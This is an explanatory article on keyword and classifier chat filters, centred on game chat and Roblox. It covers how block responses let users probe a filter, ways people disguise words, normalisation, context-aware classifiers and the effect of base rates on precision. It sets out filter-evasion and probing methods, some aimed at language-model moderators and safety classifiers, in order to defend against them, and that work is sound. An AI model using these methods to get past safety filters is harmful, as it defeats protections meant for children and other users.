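| Response | What the user learns | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing directly, if passes and blocks look the same to the sender | 0 bits |
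| Generic block | Something in the message broke a rule | 1 bit |
| Rule named | Which rule the message broke | 3 bits |
| Masked word | Which word caused the block | About 4 bits |
| Numerical score | How far the message is from the threshold | About 6.7 bits |

The order can change with the design. A service with 50 separate rules may reveal more by naming one than by masking a word, and a filter that masks the entire message reveals no more than a generic block. Rounding a score to four severity levels reduces it to two bits. The amount of information also doesn't determine who benefits from it. Naming the rule may help someone who broke it by accident, but someone probing the filter usually already knows which rule is blocking the message.

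A score reveals a lot because it shows progress even when every attempt fails. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the filter blocks two variants that score 0.93 and 0.74. A generic block gives the user no reason to prefer either, but visible scores show that the second is closer to passing. If the filter uses a linear classifier and shows its raw sum, the user could learn each word's weight by deleting that word and seeing how much the sum changes. A 16-word message would take 17 tests, one for the full message and one for each deletion. In a classifier that reads context, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so the differences would apply only to that message, but the user could still use them to decide what to change next.

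### Signals that the operator did not intend

Other users' replies often reveal that a message passed the filter. An answer to a question also shows that the reader understood it, which the filter's own response can't show.

A server's error responses can also reveal that a filter blocked something. When someone searches for a censored term on the Chinese video site Bilibili, the page shows no notice, but Knockel and colleagues found that the server returns a special error code. QQMail gave different error messages for forbidden content and for nonexistent addresses, so Knockel and Ruan could test its filter by writing to an invented address, without having a QQMail account or delivering any mail.

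QQMail's filter also leaked information about its users' contacts. It did not block mail from an address the recipient had already written to, so anyone who forged a sender's address and included forbidden content could tell from the response whether the two people had been in contact. Knockel and Ruan reported this to Tencent, which runs QQMail, and by July 2021 the trick no longer worked. An operator who adds exceptions for trusted contacts should check whether the filter's responses reveal who those contacts are.

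*Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) showed that differences in an image generator's response time can also reveal which stage of its filtering stopped a request.

### Why secrecy is not enough

If responses help people probe, an operator might decide to give none. WeChat doesn't notify the sender of a block, and the message never reaches the recipient. Ruan and colleagues still found all 531 combinations, using a group chat with three accounts of their own, two registered to Canadian phone numbers and one to a Chinese number. They sent messages from one Canadian account and checked whether the Chinese account received them.

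Blocks on search engines are harder to recognize, because an empty page may only mean that nothing matches. Knockel and colleagues got round this by writing searches that should return results whatever phrase they were testing. On one site, they searched for posts that contained the word "the" but not the phrase. There are always plenty of these, so an empty page meant that the phrase had triggered the filter. With such methods, they found more than 60,000 rules on eight platforms, several of which hid their censorship.

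Blocking a message always changes what somebody sees. A sender who can check whether the message arrived, or has a friend who can, therefore always learns at least whether it was blocked, which is all the halving example requires. Hiding the block from the sender can still keep them from learning anything more. It also means they need a second account or a cooperative reader to check, which will deter many casual users but not two friends in the same game.

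### What delay, inconsistency and hidden removal change

Delaying results slows users down but doesn't reduce what each result reveals. If every result takes ten minutes, the four halving tests take 40. Someone who plans ahead can avoid most of the wait by writing four messages so that each word appears in a different combination of them, sending them all at once and comparing the results. Delay hinders users more in live chat, where the conversation may have moved on before the result arrives. Limits on the number of attempts also slow users down. QQMail blocked Knockel and Ruan for about 24 hours when they tested too quickly, but allowed a message every 30 seconds, or 2,880 tests a day.

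Each test is less reliable if the filter behaves inconsistently. If a filter gives the wrong result at random one time in ten, all four halving tests will be right only 66% of the time. Repeating each test three times and taking the majority result raises this to 89%, but takes 12 tests instead of four. Knockel and colleagues found inconsistencies in practice, perhaps because a platform's servers had slightly different lists. They repeated their searches over several hours, and their impression was that this very rarely failed.

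Random errors are also a poor defence because a user who only wants to get one message through can keep sending the same text without understanding the filter. If the filter lets a forbidden message through one time in ten, seven attempts give the user a better than even chance. The operator can prevent this by giving exact repeats the same result, but the errors will still affect permitted messages.

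With hidden removal, the sender still sees the message in the chat, but nobody else does. The sender's screen therefore doesn't show whether the filter removed the message, and a missing reply is only weak evidence that it did. Suppose half of a player's visible messages normally get a reply. Getting no reply to one message is then only twice as likely if the filter removed it as if it didn't. After four unanswered messages in a row, the ratio is 16 to 1, provided that each had the same independent chance of a reply. The sender can find out immediately by checking the chat from a second account.

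The only way to remove the last bit is to make the result independent of the message. Something similar happened on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. After many automated searches, it stopped returning results for any search, sensitive or not, and Knockel and colleagues ended their testing of it early. This works only while the tester has no fresh account, and it makes the service useless to anyone the operator mistakes for a tester. Hidden removal also harms legitimate users, though less severely. A player who doesn't know that a permitted message was removed has no reason to reword it or complain, so the operator doesn't learn of the false positive either.

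## Extending a keyword filter to cover variants

A keyword filter with the single entry "startalk" (an invented chat app) misses "StarTalk", "s.t.a.r.t.a.l.k" and "st4rtalk". The operator could add each spelling to the list, but there are too many. Suppose that five of the letters (the s, both t's and both a's) can each appear as a small letter, a capital or a digit, and that each of the seven gaps between letters may contain a dot. This gives

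3^5 × 2^7 = 243 × 128 = 31,104 spellings.

If any of ten characters could fill each gap, instead of only a dot, there would be about 4.7 billion.

Normalisation makes such a list unnecessary by converting different spellings and characters to one standard form before the filter looks for matches. In the example, changing capitals to lowercase leaves 2^5 × 2^7 = 4,096 spellings, deleting the dots leaves 32, and changing the digits back into letters leaves one. The operator must also normalise the filter's keywords in the same way, or some of them will never match.

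The table lists these three steps and five others in an order a filter might apply them. Each step also makes the filter block some innocent text.

| Step | What it catches | Innocent text it can newly block |
|---|---|---|
| Case folding | "StarTalk" | "kite", if the list contains an app called Kite |
| Unicode normalisation and look-alikes | The name with a Cyrillic а | The Russian word "сор" (litter), if the list contains "cop" |
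| Removing separators | "s.t.a.r.t.a.l.k" | "a star talk at the planetarium" |
| Mapping digits to letters | "st4rtalk" | A score of 455, if the list contains a certain short swear word |
| Reducing repeated letters | "staaartalk" | "Bob", if the list contains "boob" |
| Approximate matching | "startolk" | "work", if the list contains "dork" |
| Phonetic matching | "startawk" | "street", with one common method |
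| Joining consecutive lines | "star", then "talk" | "look at that star", then "talk later" |

### Characters that look alike

Case folding, which turns capitals into small letters, causes almost no false matches for a name like "startalk". It causes more when an app shares its name with an ordinary word, because only the capital distinguished the two.

Look-alike characters are harder to catch. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a number, contains both the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а. Readers can't tell them apart, but a search treats them as different characters. Unicode normalisation converts decorative versions of a letter, such as full-width or bold mathematical ones, to the plain letter. It doesn't change the Cyrillic а, because that is a separate letter. Filters can handle such cases with a published table of look-alikes, which maps 6,565 characters to their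 visual equivalents, according to *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing* by the developer paultendo.

The look-alike table and Unicode normalisation conflict on 31 characters, as paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* explains. For example, the table turns the long s (ſ) into an f, which it resembles, but normalisation turns it into an s. A filter that applied the table first would change "ſtartalk" to "ftartalk" and miss it, so normalisation should come first.

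The table is part of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), a standard for identifiers such as web addresses, where a system can forbid unusual characters. A chat service can't forbid the characters people need to write in their own language. It can avoid mistakes like the one with "сор" by converting look-alikes only in words that mix two alphabets, but a variant written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes will then get through.

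Users can insert invisible characters to break up a blocked word, but some languages need these characters for correct spelling. Persian uses one to keep two letters from connecting, and the Unicode Consortium gives an example in which removing it changes "a letter" to "names". Sinhala needs another to write "Sri Lanka" correctly. The filter should therefore remove invisible characters only from the copy of the message that it searches. The moderation software of Stream, a company that sells chat services, does this and leaves the stored message as the user wrote it. Even so, a rule against either of the two Persian words would also block the other, because they are identical in the searched copy.

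### Separators, digits and repeated letters

The order of the next three steps affects what the filter misses and what it wrongly blocks. If the filter removes spaces and then reduces repeated letters to one, "start talking" becomes "starttalking" and then "startalking". That contains the name of the app, so the filter blocks anyone who asks when the teacher will start talking.

Wikipedia's edit filter, which volunteers use against vandalism, has a function that normalises text in a different order. According to Wikipedia's *Edit filter/Documentation*, it converts look-alikes first, then removes doubled characters, symbols and spaces, in that order. The phrase "start talking" therefore becomes "starttalking", which does not contain "startalk". But two identical letters separated by a dot also stay doubled, so the filter misses some real variants.

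The filter also has to convert symbols that stand for letters before it deletes the remaining symbols. Otherwise, "st@rtalk" becomes "strtalk" instead of "startalk".

Substitution tables can be short. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a system for detecting toxicity in game chat that uses just eight substitutions, including 4 for a, 5 for s and 7 for t. With so few entries, one omission can leave many spellings unconverted. Without the entry for 7, only 13,824 of the 31,104 spellings would become "startalk", and the other 17,280 would become one of three strings that still contain a 7. Some digits also stand for more than one letter. The game chat system always converts 1 to i, so it would change "starta1k" to "startaik". A filter can avoid this by accepting either i or l in place of a 1.

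Repeated letters are easier to handle safely. The filter can require each run of a letter in the message to be at least as long as the matching run in the list entry, rather than reducing every run to a single letter. "Boob" then still matches "boooob" but not the name "Bob".

Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured how much these steps help. They disguised 520 Polish test prompts in six ways and gave them to a safety classifier, with and without normalisation. Their normaliser leaves numbers unchanged, so that a score of 455 isn't converted into a swear word. On average, the disguises changed 8.7% of the classifier's decisions without normalisation and 3.0% with it. Normalisation eliminated the effect of look-alike characters. Without normalisation, repeated letters changed the most decisions, at 14.6%, and normalisation reduced this to 3.0%.

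A heavy combination of disguises was harder to undo. It changed 12.4% of decisions without normalisation and 7.8% with it. Górski and colleagues also point out that they were reversing disguises they had applied themselves, so the results are weak evidence about someone who keeps adapting. A user who is probing the filter does keep adapting, and the combined disguise is probably a better guide than the average to what such a user can achieve.

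### Approximate and phonetic matching

Normalisation reverses only anticipated changes, but approximate matching can also catch new misspellings. It usually uses edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one word into another. "Startolk" is one edit away from "startalk". Swapping two neighbouring letters takes two edits, although some versions of the measure count it as one. Swaps are common enough that *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) makes changes of order one of its five categories of disguise, along with changes of sound, look-alikes, switches to another language or alphabet, and added decoration.

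Hardly any English word is within one edit of "startalk", so an operator can safely allow one edit for it. Allowing two would block "startle". For short words, even one edit is usually too many. "Dork" is one edit away from "work", "fork", "pork", "dark" and "dorm". A four-letter word has fewer strings within one edit than an eight-letter word (about 230 compared with 430), but far more of them are real words. A cautious operator might allow no edits for entries of up to five letters and one for longer entries, and allow two only after checking what else would match.

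Phonetic matching compares how words sound. Soundex, a method devised about a century ago for indexing surnames, keeps a word's first letter and converts the consonants after it into three digits. "Startalk", "start", "started" and "street" all become S363, so Soundex is too coarse for a chat filter. A code that keeps every consonant would separate "startalk" from the other three, but words that sound alike would still match. In 2008, the free wireless service in the New Zealand town of Whakatāne blocked searches for the town's name. "Wh" in Māori is usually pronounced like an f, so the filter's phonetic analysis matched the first syllable to an English swear word.

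Sound matters more in Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of toxicity among fans of romance games, proposes converting posts to Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Mandarin, and looking for matches with known vulgar terms. This would also match plenty of innocent words, so the matches are better used to select posts for a closer check than to block them.

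### Joining consecutive lines

Splitting a word over several lines was the most frequent technique in the Roblox chats, and the steps so far miss it if the filter checks each line separately. The filter can keep each user's last few lines and search them together. When a player types "star" and then "talk", the first line is already visible, but the filter can block the second so other players don't see the full name.

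The filter can join lines only when each is a single short fragment and they arrive within a few seconds of each other. This would catch a word sent in two pieces and avoid wrongly blocking a player who types "look at that star" and then "talk later". It would not have caught the player whom Kaushik and colleagues saw giving the beginning of an app's name and then its end, because the words "ends with" came between the two parts.

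### The Scunthorpe problem

In April 1996, the internet provider AOL prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from creating accounts because the town's name contains an obscene word. This kind of false positive, now known as the Scunthorpe problem, occurs when a filter matches an entry inside a longer word. In 2004, a man in Scotland named Craig Cockburn reported that he couldn't use his surname with Hotmail. The company first told him to get past the filter by spelling his name with a zero, which is a leetspeak substitution.

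Approximate matching makes the problem worse because it also catches near misses inside longer words. With one edit allowed, "dork" matches the "dor" in "adorable" and "Labrador" and the "ork" in "New York".

The usual remedy is to match an entry only when no other letter stands directly before or after it. But a filter that removes spaces also removes these word boundaries, so it will find a three-letter swear word in "as suspected". Wikipedia's volunteers had the same problem. When someone suggested a function that combined look-alike conversion with a word search, another contributor replied on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker for Wikipedia's software, that the function would still leave the boundary problem unsolved.

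One solution is to search each message twice. The first search keeps the spaces and matches only whole words. The second joins only runs of single letters, such as "s t a r t a l k". "Start talking" passes both searches, and so does the planetarium's "star talk". But a player can also name the app by writing it as two words, and the operator has to decide whether preventing that is worth blocking messages about the planetarium's "star talk".

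Word boundaries help less in some languages. Chinese is written without spaces between words, and German joins words into compounds. A German filter that matches only whole words misses a listed word inside a compound, while one that searches inside words flags "Staatsexamen" (state examination) because it contains "sex".

The operator can keep an allowlist of innocent words that still get blocked, such as Scunthorpe. An exception should cover only the letters of the allowed word, not the whole message. Otherwise anyone could switch off the filter by adding "Scunthorpe" to a message, much as certain extra words switched off rules in QQMail's filter.

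### Reviewing and maintaining the list

For *Designing Word Filter Tools for Creator-led Comment Moderation*, Jhaver and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 people who publish videos and other content online about how they use word filters and other tools to screen comments. These creators struggled to write good filters because they couldn't easily tell what a filter was catching. On many platforms, they couldn't even search their own rules, as Jhaver says in Rutgers' *FilterBuddy tool is designed to protect minority content creators from online hate*.

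The ADL (Anti-Defamation League), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, reports that one creator interviewed had a list of more than 100 phrases, some of them alternative spellings. Three creators used no word filter because they feared losing innocent comments. Fifteen wanted to sort their entries into categories, and creators also wanted to group the spellings of a word under one entry so that they could change them all together.

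The researchers built a tool, FilterBuddy, that shows which past comments a new entry would have caught. One participant was about to block a swear word but changed her mind when she saw a friend's jokes among the matches. An operator can do the same with chat logs. If a rule for "startalk" mostly catches people who want somebody to start talking, a search of last month's messages will show it before anyone gets blocked. Language changes, so one check is not enough. Twelve of the 19 creators wanted to see how many comments each filter had caught and to inspect them, which would also reveal entries that had later started catching the wrong comments.

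Sharing lists saves work but also spreads their mistakes. A widely used public list of obscene words, started by the picture agency Shutterstock in 2012, includes terms that LGBTQ+ people use to describe themselves positively. Operators should therefore test an imported list as they would a new entry.

Without normalisation, much of the work of maintaining a filter is adding new spellings. One creator in *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of online hatred against disabled people, described "constantly updating" her filter with new variations. Normalisation removes most of this work, but every rule then depends on the same few functions, and changing one can unintentionally break rules. Developers reversed a change to the code behind Wikipedia's look-alike conversion because they first had to find all the active filters that relied on it, according to Wikimedia Phabricator.

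A small change to how spaces were handled caused similar trouble. Wikipedia's function for removing symbols had also removed spaces, and a volunteer who checked the existing filters found several that relied on this to match words with a space after each letter. The volunteer thought that in many cases the filters' authors had probably not intended to rely on it. At least 28 language editions and other wikis were asked to revise their rules within two weeks. The look-alike table also needs updating, because users keep finding characters that it lacks.

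### Rules or language models

Kaushik and colleagues recommend that filters keep using deterministic matching, which always gives the same result for the same text, to catch spelling variants. They suggest approximate matching, regular expressions (patterns that describe many spellings), and regularly updated lists of slang and code words. They expect this to be faster and cheaper than a language model, and possibly more accurate. Language models could then be reserved for serious cases such as grooming.

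Converting a short message and searching a list is very likely faster and cheaper than using a language model, because it takes only a tiny fraction of the computing. The researchers report no measurements of accuracy, and other evidence is mixed. In the English experiment by Fillies and colleagues, a language model could restore most altered spellings without help.

Language models have more trouble with Chinese. *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced characters with their visible components or with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. People identified 99% of the altered characters correctly, even without context. When 12 language models judged both the original and altered texts, only 75.7% of the decisions they got right on the originals stayed right on the altered versions. The share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share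 of harmless texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. With text input, warning the models that characters might be disguised raised the share of correct decisions they kept by only 1.0 to 1.4 points.

False alarms rose almost as much when the researchers altered only the surrounding words as when they altered only the important ones. Wang and colleagues caution operators against treating unusual characters as a sign of harm, since people also use them in dialect and creative typography. A normaliser changes the characters without flagging the message, and the list or the classifier then checks the result.

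The recommendation therefore makes most sense for long, distinctive names like "startalk", where one entry covers thousands of spellings and blocks little else. For short words, the steps that catch more variants also catch more innocent text, so it is safer to match them exactly and let a classifier judge the doubtful cases. Lists need the most work on slang. Nearly 40% of the toxic passages from the Chinese site Weibo in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* were disguised in some way, but about two thirds of those relied on the community's slang and memes, which no spelling rule can undo. The study suggests a weekly routine in which software collects new words that have become frequent, a language model assesses how people use them, and a person decides which ones to add. The language model, which is slow, then reads only a few candidates a week instead of every message.

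Even a well-kept list can miss a player who describes a blocked app instead of naming it. If Startalk's logo is a yellow rocket, anyone who has seen it will understand "the app with the yellow rocket", but the phrase contains no altered spelling that the filter could convert back to the name. The operator could add the phrase to the list, but the next player may call the rocket a spaceship. To catch descriptions like these, a filter has to use the surrounding conversation.

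## Classifiers that read the surrounding conversation

"The yellow one" is harmless as an answer to "Which car is yours?", but as an answer to "Which app do you chat on?" it breaks a rule against naming outside apps. A classifier that scores each message by itself gives both answers the same score, so at any threshold it blocks both or lets both through.

People also disclose personal information a little at a time. In one Roblox conversation that Kaushik and colleagues recorded, the players said they wanted to see each other, then described two cars, asked for an address and said they wanted to meet that day. Few of these lines would be alarming on their own, and the filter masked only one line of the published extract. A message can also matter when it asks for personal information but contains none, because blocking the question prevents the answer. ROOST, an organisation that shares free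 safety software, gives the example of "What school do you go to".

Older research found less benefit from context. *Toxicity Detection* (2020) found that context affected people's judgements in only 5.2% of one set of online comments, and found no evidence that it made classifiers more accurate. But the study sampled comments at random, and a chat line usually gives a classifier less to work with than a comment does. *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat* (2023) describes ToxBuster, a game-chat classifier that improved when it received the preceding lines. Lines averaged fewer than five words in all three of its datasets. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2025) studied Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents and found many that nobody could judge accurately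 in isolation.

The task remains hard even with context. A later version of ToxBuster, which the games company Ubisoft uses, had an average F1 of only 45% across its categories in English, according to *Unified Game Moderation* (2025). Most systems still classify each comment without its surrounding conversation, according to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026).

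An operator who includes context has to decide how much. Lu and colleagues gave their model the 50 preceding messages. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), a study of chat on a live-streaming site, used the preceding ten seconds. ToxBuster's developers also tried limiting the history to the player's own lines or those of the player's team. A history of only the player's own lines can go further back and is enough to reassemble a split word, but it leaves out the question that gives "the yellow one" its meaning.

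### Roblox's classifier for personal information

Since late 2024, Roblox has used a classifier that looks for attempts to share or ask for personal information. The company has published two versions. Version 1 scores a snippet of one user's chat lines, and version 2 also receives what other players wrote. On a refreshed company test set, version 2 scored an F1 of 90.5%, compared with 63.4% for version 1.

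According to Roblox's description of version 2, the software labels the players and joins their lines into one string before the model judges a message. Suppose one player asks "Which app do you chat on?" and another answers "the yellow one". To judge the answer, the software labels the second player "t", for target, and the first "s1". The string starts with a fixed instruction to detect abuse by t. To judge the question, the software would label the first player t instead. The labels matter because two players can break the rule together, one by asking for a detail and the other by supplying it.

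The string can contain at most 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the conversation is longer, the software drops the oldest lines and keeps the newest message. At a rough estimate of ten tokens per line, about 45 lines fit. In the two hours of Roblox video that Kaushik and colleagues transcribed by hand, players sent 10,731 messages, or about 90 a minute. A string that included everyone's messages would cover only about half a minute of such a chat, so if a player took a minute to answer a question, the software would judge the answer without the question. The string would cover more time if the software could identify players who aren't part of the exchange and leave out their messages.

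The history should also contain what players typed, not what the filter displayed. If a masked name enters the history as hash signs, the classifier can't connect it to the variant that follows.

Version 2 gives every message three scores, each with its own threshold. The scores in the last column are invented.

| What the score measures | Recommended threshold | "The yellow one" |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for personal information | 0.60 | 0.04 |
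| Giving personal information | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Directing users to another platform | 0.10 | 0.22 |

A filter that follows the recommendations would block this message under the third rule, even though the second score is higher. The three scores are independent and needn't add up to 1, so a message that gives a username on another app can exceed two thresholds.

Roblox's blocking threshold of 0.10 corresponds to a 10% chance that a message directs someone elsewhere only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about one in ten messages scoring 0.10 do so. Classifier scores often aren't calibrated, so an operator should choose thresholds by counting errors on the service's own messages, and check them again after switching to a new version of the classifier.

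The classifier must also be fast, because players expect their messages to appear at once. Roblox handles an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, or about 71,000 a second. The company says that version 1 received more than 200,000 queries a second at peak times and answered 90% of them within 100 milliseconds, though another Roblox article puts the filter's peak at 370,000. Roblox chose an encoder, a type of model that converts a text into scores without writing anything, because a model that writes out its reasoning would be far too slow. Ordinary processors prepare the text, and graphics chips run the model on many messages at once.

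Reading context takes more computation, because a classifier that receives 45 lines with each new message has to process most lines about 45 times. It still can't recognise grooming that develops over weeks. Roblox uses a separate tool for this, called Sentinel, which compares a user's recent messages with examples of harmless chat and of messages removed for endangering children, and adds up the weak signals. It refers suspicious patterns to a safety team instead of blocking messages.

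### Turning retries into training data

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and the most useful examples are violations that the current version misses. These are hard to find. If one message in 1,000 breaks the rule and the classifier catches 98% of those, a reviewer would have to read about 50,000 random messages to find one it missed.

Roblox finds reworded violations faster by selecting users whom the classifier flagged in some conversations but not in the following ones. Suppose the filter blocks a player for naming Startalk in two conversations, then finds nothing to block in the third. The player may have given up, or may have written "the app with the yellow rocket". People read the third conversation, and if they find the description, they label it as a violation and add it to the training data, which helps the next version of the classifier block that wording.

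This method starts from a blocked message, so it won't find established code words that the filter has never blocked. It can also make the classifier worse if labellers assume that anything written after a block is a bypass. Players also rephrase harmless messages that were blocked, and if the new wording is labelled as a violation, the next version of the classifier may block that too. Labellers should therefore mark a message as a violation because of what was said in the conversation, not just because it followed a block.

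Roblox's second method, uncertainty sampling, selects messages that the classifier scored neither high nor low. Labelling them helps most with borderline cases, but a well-disguised message may score low. If "the app with the yellow rocket" scores 0.02, uncertainty sampling won't select it, while the first method can still find it because earlier messages were blocked.

Both methods can only find what users have already written, and on Roblox most requests for personal information concern accounts on popular social media. A classifier trained only on such requests might do badly with email addresses or little-known apps. Roblox therefore generates artificial chat lines from combinations of context, type of information, kind of user and language. It also uses red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Moderators tried different ways of asking for and sharing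 personal information, language models altered their attempts, and the company added whatever the classifier missed to its training data.

All these methods mainly collect examples of violations. Successful appeals provide examples of false positives, and Roblox adds those to its training data too. An operator without an appeals process has to find them in some other way, or each new version of its classifier will learn mainly to block more.

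The labels themselves can be wrong. Roblox has several people label the same examples and treats agreement of at least 80% as a sign that they can apply a rule consistently. But high agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. The labellers in Lu and colleagues' study agreed on 97.2% of messages, mostly because nearly all the messages were harmless. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.11, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A more informative measure is how often labellers agree on the messages that at least one of them considered a violation.

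Roblox also used artificial data to extend the classifier from 17 languages to 189, but covering a language doesn't ensure that the classifier works well in it. Roblox reported an F1 of 94% for version 1 on English chat and 83% across all languages. In September 2025, after talks with regulators, Roblox switched off chat in Arabic-speaking countries of the Middle East. Its chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, said in The National's *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (2026) that the company wanted models that understand the Arabic children speak every day, not just the formal language. *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026) reports that the tools were still inadequate in late November 2026.

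### Larger models for uncertain cases

Even a well-trained classifier cannot classify some messages with confidence. In the three-part filter that Roblox announced in March 2026, specialised models such as the personal-information classifier pass these messages to the very large models. Roblox says that very large models often increase false positives, so using them only for uncertain cases limits both errors and delay.

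Roblox reports that the new filter cut missed cases of sharing or requesting personal information by a factor of 20. How many more violations it catches depends on the old filter's miss rate, since a 20-fold cut could mean going from 40 missed violations in 100 to two, or from two in 100 to one in 1,000. Roblox gives neither the old miss rate nor the change in false positives. Kaushik and colleagues made their recordings before the change, so the company's report is the only evidence for the figure.

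It is also surprising, because the large models receive only the messages that the specialised models are uncertain about. If nothing else had changed, those messages would have had to include at least 95% of the violations that the old filter missed. That is possible if Roblox defines "uncertain" broadly, but then the large models must process many messages. Improvements to the other two parts could also account for some of the gain.

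*GLiNER Guard* (2026) shows how quickly a larger model's workload can grow when a smaller one sends it doubtful cases. The system moderates AI chatbots using a model with 147 million parameters and one with 8 billion. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the smaller model sent 43% of users' prompts to the larger one, and together they reached an F1 of 77%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increased the F1 to 81%, but the smaller model then sent 62% of prompts to the larger one.

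Most game chat is probably easier to judge than these test prompts. But on a service with 6.1 billion messages a day, sending even 1% of them to a large model means about 700 a second on average. The operator must also either hold each of these messages until the large model has classified it, which delays the message, or show it right away, in which case other users may see a phone number before it can be blocked.

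The best way to measure uncertainty depends on what the second stage is for. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) compared ways to measure uncertainty in an inexpensive moderation model. The model's own confidence was better for choosing which decisions to pass on to reduce the harm from mistakes, while a measure based on breaking the judgement into parts was better at finding messages that people disagreed about. An operator choosing cases for human reviewers may therefore want a different measure from one choosing cases for a larger model.

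### Why most blocked messages may be innocent

Roblox reports that version 1 catches 98% of attempts to share or request personal information in English, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted messages that the filter blocks. Permitted messages can make up a much larger share of all the messages it blocks.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of Roblox's 6.1 billion daily messages breaks the rule. That makes 6.1 million violations, of which the classifier catches about 6 million. It also blocks 1% of the other 6,094 million messages, or about 61 million. Precision is therefore

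6 million / (6 million + 61 million) ≈ 9%.

Ten of every eleven blocked messages would have broken no rules. Based on Roblox's figure of 97.8 million daily users, the average user sends about 62 messages a day and would have a permitted message blocked about twice every three days.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of messages that are violations. The table holds recall at 98% and the false-positive rate at 1%.

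| Share of messages that break the rule | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

This is how a classifier can have an F1 of 94% on a test set even though most of the messages it blocks in use are innocent. At one violation per 1,000 messages, its F1 would be about 16%. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of violations than ordinary chat, because collecting enough violations from ordinary chat would mean labeling an enormous number of harmless messages.

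The one in 1,000 is an assumption, and none of the published figures here gives the share of Roblox messages that ask for or reveal personal information. Roblox says that it detected violations in as little as 0.01% of all content, including voice and images, between February and December 2024. Yet it had masked something in about 4% of the chat lines that Kaushik and colleagues recorded, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things. About one in 180 private messages to the adolescents in Lu and colleagues' study was harassment. The game-chat data used for *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* contained one extremist message for every 1,450 non-toxic ones.

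The error rates may not apply to live chat either, because they come from a test set of conversations. If that set contains many difficult cases, the classifier will make fewer mistakes on ordinary messages such as "nice house". If its false-positive rate were 0.1%, precision would be about 50%. But a classifier that misreads a conversation may block several innocent messages in a row. The 9% illustrates the effect a base rate can have and is not an estimate of how often Roblox is wrong.

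Still, the example shows how many more permitted messages a filter can block when its threshold is lowered. If a lower threshold raises recall from 98% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 2%, the filter catches 61,000 more violations a day but blocks 61 million more permitted messages, or about 1,000 for each extra violation. Roblox accepts some false positives, since it says it errs on the side of removing anything that might break a rule.

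Wrong blocks also make probing harder to find. If players reworded and resent one in ten of those first 61 million innocent messages, they would produce about 6 million harmless retries a day, as many as the violations the filter catches. People looking for violations that were reworded to get past the filter would have to read through these retries.

A second model can remove many of the wrong blocks. Lu and colleagues added one because their first model was often too sensitive. In the Roblox example, the first model would send 67 million messages a day to the second, about 1% of the total. If the second model confirms 90% of the real violations and clears 95% of the innocent messages, precision rises from 9% to 64%, while recall falls from 98% to 88%. The gain will be smaller if both models make the same mistakes, which is likely if they were trained on the same labels. The second model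 also can't catch violations that the first model missed unless the first model also sends it some messages that score below the threshold.

Kaushik and colleagues recommend reserving slower models for users whose messages the filter has already blocked repeatedly, since a few users accounted for most of the masked messages. This helps because those users break the rules more often. If one in 20 of their messages breaks the rule, the same classifier's precision is 84%, as in the table. But a simple count of blocks will also pick out players who had several messages wrongly blocked just because they talk a lot, so the operator should count only blocks that a second check has confirmed. Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, used data from a Call of Duty game to test an algorithm that learns where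 to look for toxic behaviour. It consistently did better than methods that relied only on players' past behaviour.

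## Testing a filter against people who keep trying

Most published filter scores come from fixed test sets. Researchers label a collection of messages and run every filter on it. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), an early set that included disguised spellings, tests hate speech filters with 3,728 short English messages in 29 groups. Five groups contain hateful messages with altered spelling, and 11 contain harmless messages that resemble hateful ones. The researchers kept a message only if at least four of five trained annotators agreed with its label.

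The table shows how often two commercial filters, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja, made the right decision in the winter of 2020–21.

| Messages | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred in normal spelling | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Letters left out | 74.3% | 0.0% |
| Spaces left out | 80.1% | 13.5% |
| Spaces added between letters | 74.0% | 22.5% |
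| Leetspeak | 68.2% | 16.2% |
| Harmless messages that quote hatred to condemn it | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective caught nearly all the plainly spelled hateful messages but missed almost a third of those written in leetspeak. It also flagged most of the messages objecting to hatred. SiftNinja flagged far fewer of these, but only because it let nearly everything through.

These figures describe a single attempt. Suppose a user disguises one message in each of the five ways, and Perspective's mistakes are independent. The chance that it catches all five versions is

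0.887 × 0.743 × 0.801 × 0.740 × 0.682 ≈ 0.27,

so at least one version gets through 73% of the time. The real share is probably lower, because a filter that catches one version of a message is more likely to catch the next. But it can't be lower than 32%, the share that Perspective missed in leetspeak alone.

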